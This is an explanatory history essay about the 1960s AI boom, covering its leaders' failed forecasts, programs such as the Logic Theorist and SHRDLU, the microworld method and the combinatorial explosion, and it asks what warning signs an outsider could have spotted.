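# Warning signs in the 1960s AI boom, and whether 2020s AI shows them

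## The 1960s AI boom and its leaders' forecasts

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things that take intelligence in people, such as proving theorems, playing chess or following a conversation. The field took its name from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Over the next fifteen years or so, its leaders built programs that did some of these things on a small scale. Several of them also forecast in print that machines would match or overtake people within a few decades. Machines did not do so by the forecast dates, and by the early 1970s funders in the United States and Britain were cutting back.

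The episode is now often cited as a reason to doubt later forecasts about AI, including those of the 2020s. But as Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) points out, overoptimism in 1957 does not prove later optimism unfounded. The failed forecasts help us judge later ones only if something at the time distinguished them from forecasts that came true. To look for such a difference, we need to know what the forecasters were building and what they wrote.

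### How the programs worked

Most AI of the period was symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by rules that people wrote. Gigerenzer and Goldstein write in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that two of its founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, held that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence". This matters for the forecasts because, if symbols and rules are sufficient, the programs of 1957 were already the right kind, and researchers only had to write more and better rules.

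The main technique was heuristic search, which means looking for a solution by trying sequences of steps, with rules of thumb to decide which to try first. In the sliding puzzle, for example, eight numbered tiles share a frame with nine places. A program can store each arrangement as a string of symbols and use rules to list the legal slides from there. It could try every possible sequence of slides, but a heuristic program first tries the slide that leaves the fewest tiles out of place. This usually saves a lot of work, but there is no guarantee, because some solutions require temporarily moving a tile out of its proper place.

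The Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw, compared its current state with the goal and chose steps that reduced the difference. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, also worked backwards from the goal and set subgoals along the way, as Pamela McCorduck's *This Could Be Important* recounts. According to National Academies Press' *Allen Newell*, it set the pattern for AI research for almost a decade.

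A microworld, or toy domain, is a deliberately simplified setting, such as blocks on a table, in which researchers build and demonstrate a program. A programmer can write a short list of every relevant fact about the table, namely which blocks there are, their shapes and colours, and how they are stacked, but nobody can do this for an office or a street.

The founders of AI had a record of modelling a simple version of a complex problem and then building up, which was a respectable way to work. *AI prediction case study 1* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2013) suggests that this approach explains much of their confidence. Computers were also already doing mathematics that only clever people could do, and nobody had good reason to suspect that parsing an English sentence would be much harder.

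### From Dartmouth to 1973

The dates below come mostly from two histories. Muehlhauser (2016), writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, traced early AI forecasts to their original texts. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, followed the promises AI researchers made to their funders.

- 1956: John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon bring researchers together at Dartmouth. Their proposal rests on the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. It asks for ten men and two months, and expects "a significant advance" on at least one problem such as language or abstraction.
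- 1957: Simon presents four ten-year predictions to an audience of operations researchers.
- 1958: The US Defense Department, reacting to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, founds ARPA (later DARPA), which becomes the main funder of American AI.
- 1963: McCarthy starts the Stanford AI project. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that its goal was a fully intelligent machine in a decade.
- 1965: The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus publishes a long critique of the field through the RAND Corporation.
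- 1966: A US advisory committee, ALPAC, reports unfavourably on machine translation, and the government stops paying for it.
- 1969: Minsky and Seymour Papert publish proofs of what simple neural networks, a rival to symbolic AI, cannot do. Money for that approach soon dwindles.
- 1973: The mathematician James Lighthill delivers a critical report to the British government, which then ends support for AI at all but two universities. ARPA's spending on AI falls at about the same time.

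Historians disagree about how sharply the boom ended. Nils Nilsson, who worked on AI at Stanford Research Institute through these years, dates a second boom from about 1975. But the histories Muehlhauser read agree that by the early to mid 1970s, most researchers had begun to see how far off general machine intelligence was.

### Simon and Newell's four predictions

On 14 November 1957 Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written it with Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). *Heuristic Problem Solving* distinguishes well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known method, from ill-structured ones. Most executive decisions are ill-structured. For example, no formula can supply the wording of a sick-leave policy. Simon told the audience that heuristic programs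 had begun to make ill-structured problems tractable, though he warned that successful examples were "still very few".

He then made four predictions for the next ten years. A digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would also discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and one would write music that critics found to have considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements describing such programs.

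The best-known passage of the speech comes after the list. Simon said that machines "that think, that learn, and that create" already existed, and that in a "visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". As Muehlhauser notes, this broader claim had no date, so the ten-year deadline does not apply to it. When the mathematician Richard Bellman objected to applying such words to machines, Simon and Newell replied that they used the words to mean "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

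All four predictions missed their deadline, by different margins.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in 1997, forty years after the speech. Sullivan (1997) notes in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* that no major chess body had staged the match as a world championship. Many early researchers thought that finding the essence of great chess would reveal the core of human thought. But Deep Blue won by what Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) calls brute force, and its victory did not produce a general problem-solver.

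Sullivan's closest match for the predicted theorem is a 1996 proof, in which software at Argonne National Laboratory settled a question Herbert Robbins had posed in the 1930s. The program proved the result but did not come up with it, so even this proof met only half of the prediction.

The music prediction is harder to score because it doesn't specify which critics or how much aesthetic value would count. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music in 1957, and Simon reported that a "competent judge" found the output aesthetically interesting. Forty years later, Sullivan could not name any computer-written music that fit the prediction.

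The psychology prediction failed because psychologists lacked computers they could readily use. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found from the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies that it had still run no simulations of thinking by 1969, even though its co-founder George Miller was sympathetic to the new ideas. In an average week of 1965–66, its computer was in use for 83 hours, 56 of which went to debugging and maintenance. Psychologists widely adopted the view of the mind as a computer only when personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s, roughly a decade later than predicted.

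Simon largely stood by his predictions. He admitted that he had been off by a factor of four on chess, according to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, an encyclopedia.com entry. In a 1998 email to the computer scientist William Rapaport, he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that in the same position he would make them again. The predictions are defensible as claims about the direction of progress, but not as a guide for anyone planning for 1967.

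### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He reprinted this forecast, his most quoted, in 1965. On its own, the sentence reads as a forecast of human-level AI and mass job losses by 1980.

Simon's forecast was part of an argument about comparative advantage, the economic principle that work goes to whoever is relatively best at it, even where one party is better at everything. He used the principle to predict that people in 1980 would still hold jobs in rough and irregular surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, along with jobs in some kinds of open-ended problem solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser concludes that it "isn't so clear" that Simon had human-level machines in mind.

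The context shows that Simon did not predict that people would have nothing left to do, as the popular reading suggests. It does less to correct the other part of that reading, that he expected machines to be able to do all human work. Comparative advantage leaves work for people even when machines can do all of it, and Simon introduced his sentence with the word "technologically". Taken at face value, the technical claim was wrong. Daniel Crevier, in a history of the field that Muehlhauser quotes, judged that at the end of the 1970s the intelligent machine "seemed no closer than at the end of the 1960s".

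### Good's moving date

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, made more dated forecasts than anyone. In his first work on the subject, a 1959 lecture for IBM called *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. That puts it between about 1972 and 1989. He was assuming that such a brain would be built within a century, which he thought more likely than not.

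In 1962 Good gave 1978 as his estimated date, at a cost of around $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good now thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, plus or minus ten years. In these figures, which Muehlhauser collected, Good's central date moved from 1979 to 1994 in eleven years, although the wording of the target also changed. No such machine had appeared by 2004, the end of his last range.

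Good's forecast is hard to use as evidence against symbolic AI, because he did not expect symbolic AI to produce an ultraintelligent machine. He thought the first such machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does. He also acknowledged that he was speculating, and wrote that the machine would not reach the drawing board "until many people have talked big, and others have built small".

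### Minsky, in print and in *Life*

Minsky, a co-founder of AI research at MIT, forecast in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. By 1967 he was more confident. He was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, this should have happened between 1992 and 1997. In 1995, Nilsson was still explaining that researchers had turned away from general systems because building them was "very hard".

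A third forecast attributed to Minsky is far more extreme, but it probably should not be held against him. In the *Life* article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted him as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal, and called the quotation "made up" in a later interview. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the article, accused Darrach of describing demonstrations that never took place and printing imaginary quotations. The article also misspells the robot's name, Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald Turing".

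Minsky may have said something of the kind in conversation. Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, recalls that as he prepared to interview Minsky in 1993, a former associate warned him about Minsky's "outrageous utterances" and advised him to use only what Minsky would say three times. But the only evidence for the wording is an unreliable article, and Muehlhauser could not find a copy of the rebuttal. Writers still repeat the line as fact, including Smith (2022) in *Chatbots*. The 1967 sentence is safer evidence of a mistaken forecast because it is in Minsky's own book.

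### What would count as a warning sign

Only a handful of people made these forecasts. Muehlhauser found that most early AI publications contain no predictions about how fast the field would move, and many contemporaries were unconvinced by the optimists. It is therefore useful to ask how an outsider could have told that the optimists were wrong. A good warning sign would have been visible before the forecasts failed and would distinguish failures from technologies that succeeded.

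For the four ten-year predictions, "before" means before the end of 1967. For the longer forecasts, 1973 is a fair cut-off because most researchers had lost their early confidence by about then. Good's sliding date meets the 1973 cut-off, since anyone who had read his papers could have noticed it in 1970.

In the years after Dartmouth, Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote a famous checkers program, published predictions for 1984. He reviewed them in a 1981 talk, preserved in the SAILDART archive (1985). He had correctly predicted that computers would become far smaller, faster and cheaper, and that they would take over business records, a prediction that drew some of his most critical mail. He had wrongly predicted that machine learning would be part of every operating system, and he was much too early about translation by telephone and watching any film at home on request. Samuel admitted that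 he had made his predictions as advanced as he could so that people would "sit up and notice". But an observer who dismissed them all for their boldness would also have rejected his correct forecast about computers in business.

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know how something turned out, to believe that it was inevitable and that those present should have known. It also distorts memory, so that people sincerely recall having expected what happened. This could have affected Minsky, who later recalled that around 1970 he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of McCarthy saying anything like this is from 1977, and the earliest of Minsky agreeing is from 1981.

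## What the demonstration programs could do

Simon, Newell and Minsky had working programs to show when they made their forecasts. A demonstration is a kind of experiment, so it makes sense to ask how broad the task was, how often the program succeeded, who picked the problems, and how much the programmer had worked out in advance. For most of the famous programs, readers at the time could have found the answers in the original papers.

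### Eight programs and their results

| Program | Task | Result | Who chose the problems | What the programmer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Theorist (1956) | Proofs in elementary logic | Proved 38 of 52 theorems | A textbook's authors | Axioms, proof methods, rules of thumb |
| General Problem Solver (1957) | Puzzles with a stated start, goal and moves | Handled eleven kinds of task by 1969 | Mostly the builders | A full description of each task |
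| Samuel's checkers player (1959) | The whole game of checkers | Beat its author, lost to the best players | Its opponents | Rules and 38 measures of a position |
| Gelernter's geometry prover (1959) | School geometry | Proved many textbook and examination theorems | Textbook authors and examiners | Known theorems and a diagram given as coordinates |
| Slagle's SAINT (1961) | First-year calculus integrals | Solved 52 of 54 examination problems | MIT's examiners | Standard integrals and ways to transform a problem |
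| Bobrow's STUDENT (1964) | Algebra problems in simple English | Did fairly well on a set of simple problems | The builder | Sentence patterns |
| Evans's ANALOGY (1964) | Geometric puzzles from intelligence tests | Matched fifteen-year-olds | Test publishers | Shapes, relations and hand-coded figures |
| Winograd's SHRDLU (1970) | Conversation about toy blocks | One published dialogue of 44 entries, no score | The builder | Grammar, dictionary and a complete model of the table |

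The Logic Theorist had a fairer test than most demonstration programs. In *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957), Newell, Shaw and Simon reported giving it the first 52 theorems from a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical basis of mathematics. They chose the chapter but not the individual theorems, and they kept the book's order so that the program could use earlier theorems in later proofs. According to the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999), many people regard the Logic Theorist as the first successful AI program.

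However, the chapter covers the simplest branch of logic, where a routine procedure can settle whether any statement is a theorem. By 1960 the logician Hao Wang had used such a procedure to prove all of the book's 200 or so theorems in that branch in a few minutes of computing. The score of 38 out of 52 therefore showed that rules of thumb could find proofs, but not that they were needed for these theorems.

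Newell and Simon wanted the General Problem Solver to be more general, and they kept its method separate from the facts of any one task. The National Research Council credits it with solving a range of problems that people find hard, and solving them as people do. One was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from peg to peg. But for every new task, somebody had to do a good part of the solving beforehand by writing down the objects, the legal moves, the differences that mattered, and which moves reduced which differences.

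STUDENT turned sentences into equations. Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU, gave an example in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (1974). In it, the number of customers Tom gets is twice the square of twenty percent of the number of advertisements he runs, and he runs 45. With C for customers and A for advertisements, the equations are C = 2 × (0.2 × A)² and A = 45, which give C = 162. The program produced them by matching patterns, treating the whole phrase "the number of customers Tom gets" as one variable and "of" in the right place as multiplication. If a user asked how many people buy things from Tom, the program could not connect buying with customers. Winograd recalled that STUDENT still caused a good deal of excitement because it showed a computer solving problems stated in language.

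ANALOGY solved puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to which of these?" *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1972) explains the method with a puzzle in which a big circle moves down between figures A and B. The program describes A and C, works out how the description of A must change to fit B, and makes the same change to the description of C. If the result fits one answer much better than the others, the program picks that answer. Otherwise it starts again with different descriptions. For example, "the big circle moves down" does not work when C contains a triangle, but "the big figure moves down" works for both.

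Minsky and Papert wrote that the program's score surprised many people, who had assumed such a simple scheme could not come near human performance. They also wrote that the program handled only one kind of problem and did not improve with experience. Evans had typed in each figure as a list of lines and curves, so the program did not have to interpret a picture.

### How SHRDLU carried out a command

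SHRDLU was the most impressive of the eight, and Winograd documented it in unusual detail. He wrote it at MIT between 1968 and 1970. A person typed English on a teletype, and the program typed replies and moved drawings of blocks on a screen. The drawn table held five blocks, three pyramids and a box. Others in the laboratory were building robots that moved real blocks, but SHRDLU never controlled an arm, as Winograd told Vendelø in *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (2002). Winograd's *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* presented SHRDLU as a system that answers questions, carries out commands and accepts information in ordinary English.

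One command in the published dialogue, "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", is grammatically ambiguous. Either the pyramid already on the block should go into the box, or the pyramid should go onto the block that is in the box.

The parser works through the sentence looking for phrases. It first groups "the blue pyramid on the block" as the description of a single object, then checks this guess before parsing the rest of the sentence.

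A second set of procedures turns the phrase "the blue pyramid on the block" into a search of the program's stored facts, such as "B1 is a block", "B1 is red" and "B1 supports B2". The search tries one object after another and backs up whenever an object fails a condition. Since the phrase begins with "the", the user must have a particular object in mind. The search finds no blue pyramid on a block, so the parser drops its first grouping and takes "the blue pyramid" as the thing to move and "on the block in the box" as the destination.

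**Planning.** Winograd wrote a procedure for each kind of action, and these procedures set subgoals for one another. To put an object somewhere, the program finds a large enough free space, grasps the object, moves the hand and lets go. Before it can grasp anything, the hand must be empty and the object must have nothing on top of it. Minsky and Papert trace what happens when the program has to grasp block B1 while the hand is holding B2. The goals pile up in this order:

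1. Grasp B1.
2. Get rid of B2.
3. Put B2 on the table.
4. Put B2 at position (453, 201, 0).
5. Move the hand to (553, 301, 100).

The program records an object's position as the coordinates of its front lower left corner, but the hand grips the centre of the top. For a block of width w, depth d and height h with its corner at (x, y, z), the hand has to go to (x + w/2, y + d/2, z + h). Based on the numbers above, B2 must be 200 units wide, 200 deep and 100 high.

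If something is standing on B1, the program has to move that as well. To move it, the program has to grasp it, so the grasping procedure calls itself. The program works out the whole sequence before the hand moves. When a step is impossible, the program goes back to its last choice and tries an alternative.

**Explaining.** The program also stores its larger goals and when each began and ended. To answer a "why" question, it reports the goal one level up. In the dialogue, Winograd asks why it picked up a pyramid and keeps asking why. The answers go from "to get rid of it" to "because you asked me to" in five steps. This is self-knowledge in a limited way, since the reasons given are the ones that produced the actions.

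### Which steps needed a small, fully known world

SHRDLU could reject the wrong reading of the pyramid command because its list of facts was complete. If the list had no blue pyramid on a block, there wasn't one on the table. AI researchers now call this the closed-world assumption. It is safe for eight toys and a box, but it fails in an office, where the lack of a record for a blue folder is little evidence that the folder doesn't exist.

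Much of the dialogue's fluency depends on the same assumption. The program can count the blocks that are not in the box. When Winograd types that five blocks were to the left of the box at an earlier moment, the program corrects him and lists the four that were. Ownership was the only subject on which Winograd gave the program no facts, and it accepts whatever the user types about who owns what.

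Choosing between word meanings was also easy in SHRDLU's tabletop world. The program's dictionary gives "contain" one meaning for a box and another for a stack, so SHRDLU only has to check the type of object. "Pick up" means "grasp" when applied to one block and "put away in the box" when applied to all the toys. These rules are sensible, but a programmer has to think of each one.

The physics was even simpler. Blocks never rotated. Each object rested on whatever lay directly below its centre of gravity, so it could have only one support. Minsky and Papert point out that the program therefore could not recognise that a simple bridge has support. The hand gripped like a magnet and never missed. Only the hand moved the blocks, so a plan that was correct when the program made it was still correct when the hand carried it out.

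Two exchanges show how the program stored its knowledge. Winograd asked whether a pyramid could support a pyramid, and the program replied, "I don't know." He then told it to stack up two pyramids, and it tried, failed and replied, "I can't." The limit was somewhere in its procedures for finding space and releasing objects, but the program could not inspect those procedures to answer his question.

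The grammar was less tied to blocks than the rest of the program. Winograd's parser handled nested clauses, complex tenses and pronouns that referred to earlier sentences. Minsky and Papert called the fluency genuine "to an extent", but they told readers to approach the dialogue "with some skepticism". They wrote that the vocabulary was thin and that "the conversation works because the human operator stays closely within the boundaries" of what the system could understand.

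### What Winograd said about extending it

Winograd listed the program's shortcomings in his 1974 Tokyo lectures. It could not deal with hypothetical statements and accepted only a limited range of new facts. More fundamentally, he worried about how people use knowledge of the world and of each other to understand ordinary remarks.

Winograd gave the example "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." Here "it" means the bottle if the speaker has just asked where the furniture polish is, but probably the table if the speaker has just asked for the tool box. A listener works this out by knowing that spilled Coke damages a finish, that tools can mend a table but not a bottle, and that people usually mention an accident to explain a request. SHRDLU chose between possible meanings of "it" using rules about grammar and about what had recently been mentioned. Winograd wrote that these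 rules "touch only the tiniest bit of the relevant knowledge".

He concluded that to translate a text such as a newspaper, programmers would have to build in all the varied knowledge a reader brings to it. He used the blocks to avoid this problem. With only "a tiny bit of the world to talk about", he could give the program deep knowledge of its subject and study how grammar, meaning and reasoning work together.

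This was a reasonable way to do research, but it makes SHRDLU weak evidence about whether a program could understand newspapers. Winograd believed a program would need knowledge most of all for that task, and he had left it out.

### The case for microworlds

Minsky and Papert defended the method by saying that other sciences work this way. They argued that researchers in a young science do best by gaining "a very deep and thorough understanding of a few particular problems". People often asked why their laboratory spent so much effort on special problems such as machine vision. They replied that without such cases, researchers risked fruitless speculation.

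Minsky and Papert's main illustration is an engineer studying a mechanical system. She first pretends that its parts are perfectly rigid and that there is no friction. Her equations then predict an absurd result, infinite resistance to vibration at a certain frequency. She has seen this sort of absurdity before and knows that it marks a real resonance nearby, so she adds damping to the model and studies that range of frequencies again. Minsky and Papert call each of her models a micro-world, a fairyland in which almost every statement would be "literally false" if made about real things.

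They planned to do the same for common sense. The laboratory would build a collection of small models, each a complete problem-solver for its own subject, and then learn "how to knit them together".

Much depends on whether blocks resemble the engineer's first model. She knows how her simplification misleads and which term to add next, because the same physics covers both the simple model and the better one. Nobody had a comparable theory of common sense from which a programmer could work out what to add to a table of blocks to get closer to a kitchen. Minsky and Papert more or less conceded this, writing that they did "not yet know enough about this problem of common sense", that one could fill a small book with the knowledge needed to get to the airport or change a tire, and that "each new problem area fills a new catalogue."

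They did expect the catalogues to get shorter, because once a system had enough knowledge, a new problem might need only a few more facts. But they thought it was unreasonable to expect this until a system knew about as much as a child learns in elementary school, and no program was close to that.

### What happened when people tried to widen the domain

Language programs improved between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s. Winograd describes an early group, including STUDENT and SIR, that largely ignored grammar. SIR answered questions such as whether a nostril is part of a professor, but it recognised only about a dozen sentence patterns, and its author had to write special code to handle combinations of relations. Six or seven years later, SHRDLU and its contemporaries handled far more of English, but no wider a range of subjects. Winograd says they managed this by restricting conversation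 to a very narrow domain.

Among contemporary programs, LUNAR came closest to practical use. William Woods built it to answer geologists' questions about the rocks that astronauts had brought back from the moon. Its data came from NASA, and its intended users were scientists who had no part in building it. When geologists put 111 questions to it at a conference in 1971, it answered about 78 percent of them correctly. Winograd observed, though, that it held data on many samples but only a few kinds of fact about each. It was also built from scratch, with its own grammar and query language, rather than by extending Winograd's blocks program.

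Children's stories were the obvious next step toward common sense. Minsky had suggested them to Winograd as a subject because he thought they were much simpler than stories for adults. Winograd told Vendelø that he was not so sure, and he chose to work on blocks instead. Another student, Eugene Charniak, took on the stories. Following a story for six-year-olds requires an understanding of time, planning, wanting and owning, and Minsky and Papert introduced Charniak's project by remarking that any six-year-old understands more about these things than any of their current programs.

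By 1974, Winograd reported, most work had become "much more fragmented", with people building components that they hoped to combine in future large systems. Speech understanding was an exception. The fragmentation suggests that SHRDLU's successors were not moving steadily from blocks to more complex settings such as rooms and streets.

The program was also hard to build on. Dave McDonald, Winograd's first research student, recalls on the web page *SHRDLU resurrection* that Winograd patched the running program directly in the rush before his thesis defence and never copied the changes back into his source code. McDonald and others rewrote a lot of it, but the original gradually stopped working as the laboratory's computer system changed. Research software often ends up like this, so we can infer little from this about symbolic AI, but it meant outsiders had to rely heavily on the published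 dialogue.

In 2000, Winograd told Vendelø that the field was "still missing the basic knowledge" it needed. When he was a student, people argued heatedly about whether a computer would need full logical understanding to recognise speech. By 2000, dictation programs were up to 90 percent accurate without any logical understanding, by using statistics on large amounts of data. Winograd said that nobody in the MIT laboratory had even mentioned statistics when he was there.

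### What a reader could have noticed

The easiest warning sign to check was whether a program's builder had also chosen its test problems. Winograd wrote both his program and the sentences he typed into it. Most entries in the dialogue demonstrate a new ability, which is a good way to explain the program but doesn't show how often it would have failed on a stranger's sentences. The builders of a 1954 machine translation demonstration had also chosen their own sentences.

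Patrick Winston's program at MIT learned what an arch is from drawings of blocks. It reached a good definition after four examples, but a teacher had picked them. Minsky and Papert acknowledged that examples in the wrong order could send it "irreparably off the track".

Dialogue programs are particularly hard to judge from their output alone. Joseph Weizenbaum showed this in 1966 with ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist by matching a few patterns. It might respond to any sentence containing the word "mother" by asking to hear more about the user's family. Winograd noted that it would do so even if the sentence was about a prince whose mother was the queen. He concluded that people read their own ideas of understanding into a program's replies, and that a good reply may come from a special-purpose trick. SHRDLU did much more than ELIZA, but people could tell only by reading how it worked.

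Several of the eight programs pass this check. James Slagle tested SAINT on 54 problems from MIT's final examinations in first-year calculus, and it solved 52 of them, taking about two minutes on each. Herbert Gelernter also used textbook and examination problems. These results held up. SAINT's successors at MIT led to MACSYMA, which did symbolic mathematics for working scientists. By 1972 Minsky and Papert were citing it as an example of knowledge that is logically deep but narrow. So testing a program on other people's problems was a good way to predict whether it would be useful at its own task, but not whether it had general intelligence, since a program can pass a calculus examination without being able to read a story.

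The programs' reliance on hand-written knowledge is more useful for judging the general forecasts. Minsky and Papert acknowledged in January 1972 that each of their "toy" programs could do "only one kind of thing", and that getting one to do something else "almost always requires major revisions and redesign". Readers of the papers on the General Problem Solver and STUDENT could have seen this in the 1960s. MACSYMA also relied on hand-written knowledge, and it worked, so this reliance does not consistently separate failures from successes. But it counts against a forecast that machines will soon do everything, because somebody has to write the knowledge for everything. An observer could have asked whether the fifth domain took less work than the first, but no one had figures suggesting that it did.

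*SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias*, an online essay, argues that it was "not obvious that they were going wrong at the time". This seems right about the method as a whole, since in 1971 nobody had shown that common sense could not be broken into microworlds, and SHRDLU was a real advance on earlier work. But the demonstration's own supporters had already described its limits in print. In a preface to Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the Harvard computer scientist Anthony Oettinger also wrote of AI's "enormous and admitted difficulty" in determining what is relevant when nobody has artificially constrained the environment.

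Samuel's checkers program was the main, though partial, exception to hand-written knowledge. Samuel wrote 38 measures of a board position, and the program learned from play which to use and how much weight to give them. It soon played better than he did. It also faced opponents he did not control. In 1962 it won a well-publicised game against a strong player, Robert Nealey, and in 1966 it lost all eight games against the two contenders for the world title.

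Minsky and Papert thought this kind of learning would not lead to further progress because, they argued, it produced only a set of numbers that a program could not use to learn better. They knew some researchers hoped to extend the approach to networks with many layers. They suspected that the difficulty was "fundamental", but admitted they could not prove it. Today's neural networks do learn by small numerical adjustments across many layers. A reader in 1972 who accepted everything in their report would have understood what the blocks programs could not do, but misjudged which of the eight had the most promising method.

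## Why methods that solved small problems failed on large ones

A large enough staff could, in principle, have kept writing down facts for programs to use, but the programs also had to search for solutions, and more facts would not have fixed that. The number of possible sequences of steps grows so quickly with the length of a solution that faster computers barely help. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion, and Lighthill later made it central to his report. Anyone could have calculated it in 1957, but it is harder to say what they should have concluded, because machines eventually mastered several problems with enormous numbers of possibilities.

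### Why faster computers barely help

The branching factor, b, is the average number of options at each step of a search. If a program has b options for its first step and b more after each of those, it has b × b sequences of two steps. For a solution d steps long, there are about $b^d$ sequences. With ten options per step, there are a thousand sequences of three steps and a million of six.

A machine that can examine N sequences in the time available can look d steps ahead, where $b^d = N$, so d = log N / log b. A machine S times faster can examine S × N sequences. Since log(S × N) = log S + log N, the number of further steps it gains is only

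$$\frac{\log S}{\log b}$$

In chess, a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. If a move by either side counts as one step, a program has to examine 35 positions to look one step ahead, 1,225 to look two ahead and about 1.5 million to look four ahead. If a machine can just manage four steps, one a thousand times faster can look about 1.9 steps further (log 1,000 / log 35), or roughly one more move for each player.

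The mathematician Claude Shannon did a similar calculation before any computer had played a full game of chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), he assumed 30 legal moves per position, based on a count from master games. A move by White and a reply by Black then give about a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives $10^{120}$. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one line of play every microsecond would need over $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. (His figures give about $10^{106}$ years, but the conclusion is the same.) He also considered a dictionary listing the right move for every position, but rejected it because it would need roughly $10^{43}$ entries.

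The toy blocks of the microworlds have the same problem. To count the ways of stacking n labelled blocks, line them up in any of n! orders, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Then cut the line into k stacks by choosing k − 1 of the n − 1 gaps. Where the stacks stand on the table doesn't matter, so this counts each arrangement k! times. Dividing by k! and adding up over every possible number of stacks gives

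$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \binom{n-1}{k-1}\frac{n!}{k!}$$

For three blocks the sum is 6 + 6 + 1 = 13.

| Blocks | Arrangements | Time to inspect them all at a million a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 13 microseconds |
| 5 | 501 | Half a millisecond |
| 10 | 58,941,091 | One minute |
| 15 | About $6.6 \times 10^{13}$ | Two years |
| 20 | About $3.3 \times 10^{20}$ | Ten million years |

The same kind of count gives 9,276 arrangements for SHRDLU's five blocks and three pyramids, assuming nothing can stand on a pyramid and ignoring the box and the exact position of each stack. A 1970 computer could have searched that many arrangements with a fairly simple method, so success on this problem was little evidence that a program could handle a table with twenty blocks.

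These figures are for exhaustive search, which heuristics are meant to avoid. Suppose a rule of thumb picks out the five most promising of the 35 chess moves and the program ignores the rest. If the program can examine a billion positions, it can now look almost 13 steps ahead instead of almost six. The growth is still exponential, though, and the program will never find a good move that its rule of thumb excludes.

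### The same growth in theorem proving

The Logic Theorist worked in a branch of logic where every statement is either true or false. Trying every combination of truth values for a formula's letters will show whether the formula is always true. A formula with n letters has $2^n$ combinations. The theorems in *Principia Mathematica* have only a handful of letters each, and five letters give 32 combinations. Fifty letters give about $10^{15}$, which would take 36 years to try at a million a second.

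Even earlier, in 1954, the logician Martin Davis programmed a computer in Princeton with a procedure, published in 1929, that can decide whether any statement about adding whole numbers is true. The program's "great triumph", Davis writes in *Early History of ATP*, was a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. He explains that the procedure is now known to have worse than exponential complexity, so it is "not surprising that this program did not perform very well".

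Most of mathematics also needs statements about "all" or "some" objects. Around 1960, provers handled these by substituting particular objects for the variables and testing the resulting statements for a contradiction. If a statement has five variables and there are ten objects, there are $10^5$, or 100,000, ways to fill it in. With twenty objects, there are 3.2 million.

Davis and Putnam published a faster way of doing the testing in 1960. They reported that an IBM 704 running an earlier prover, by Paul Gilmore, had worked on one formula for 21 minutes without a result. They solved it by hand in 30 minutes with their own method. The comparison shows how much a better method can help, even when the calculation is done much more slowly, but it covers only one formula, which they chose.

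In 1965 Alan Robinson published a method called resolution, which avoids most of the substitution. According to *The Birth of Prolog* (Bembenek, 2016), Robinson thought existing provers ran into avoidable combinatorial problems because they relied on simple principles of inference. Logicians had designed those principles so that people could follow each step. Robinson designed his single rule for machines, which can take bigger steps.

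Resolution takes two statements, one containing a claim and the other its denial, and combines what is left of them. It derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C". To prove a theorem, the program adds the theorem's denial to the axioms and looks for a contradiction.

For example, suppose the axioms are "if x supports y, then x is below y" and "B1 supports B2", and the program has to prove that B1 is below B2. It adds the denial, "B1 is not below B2". Matching this against the first axiom sets x to B1 and y to B2, so B1 does not support B2. That contradicts the second axiom, which completes the proof. With eight objects on the table, a program that substituted objects for x and y first could have written out 64 versions of the first axiom, while resolution needed only one.

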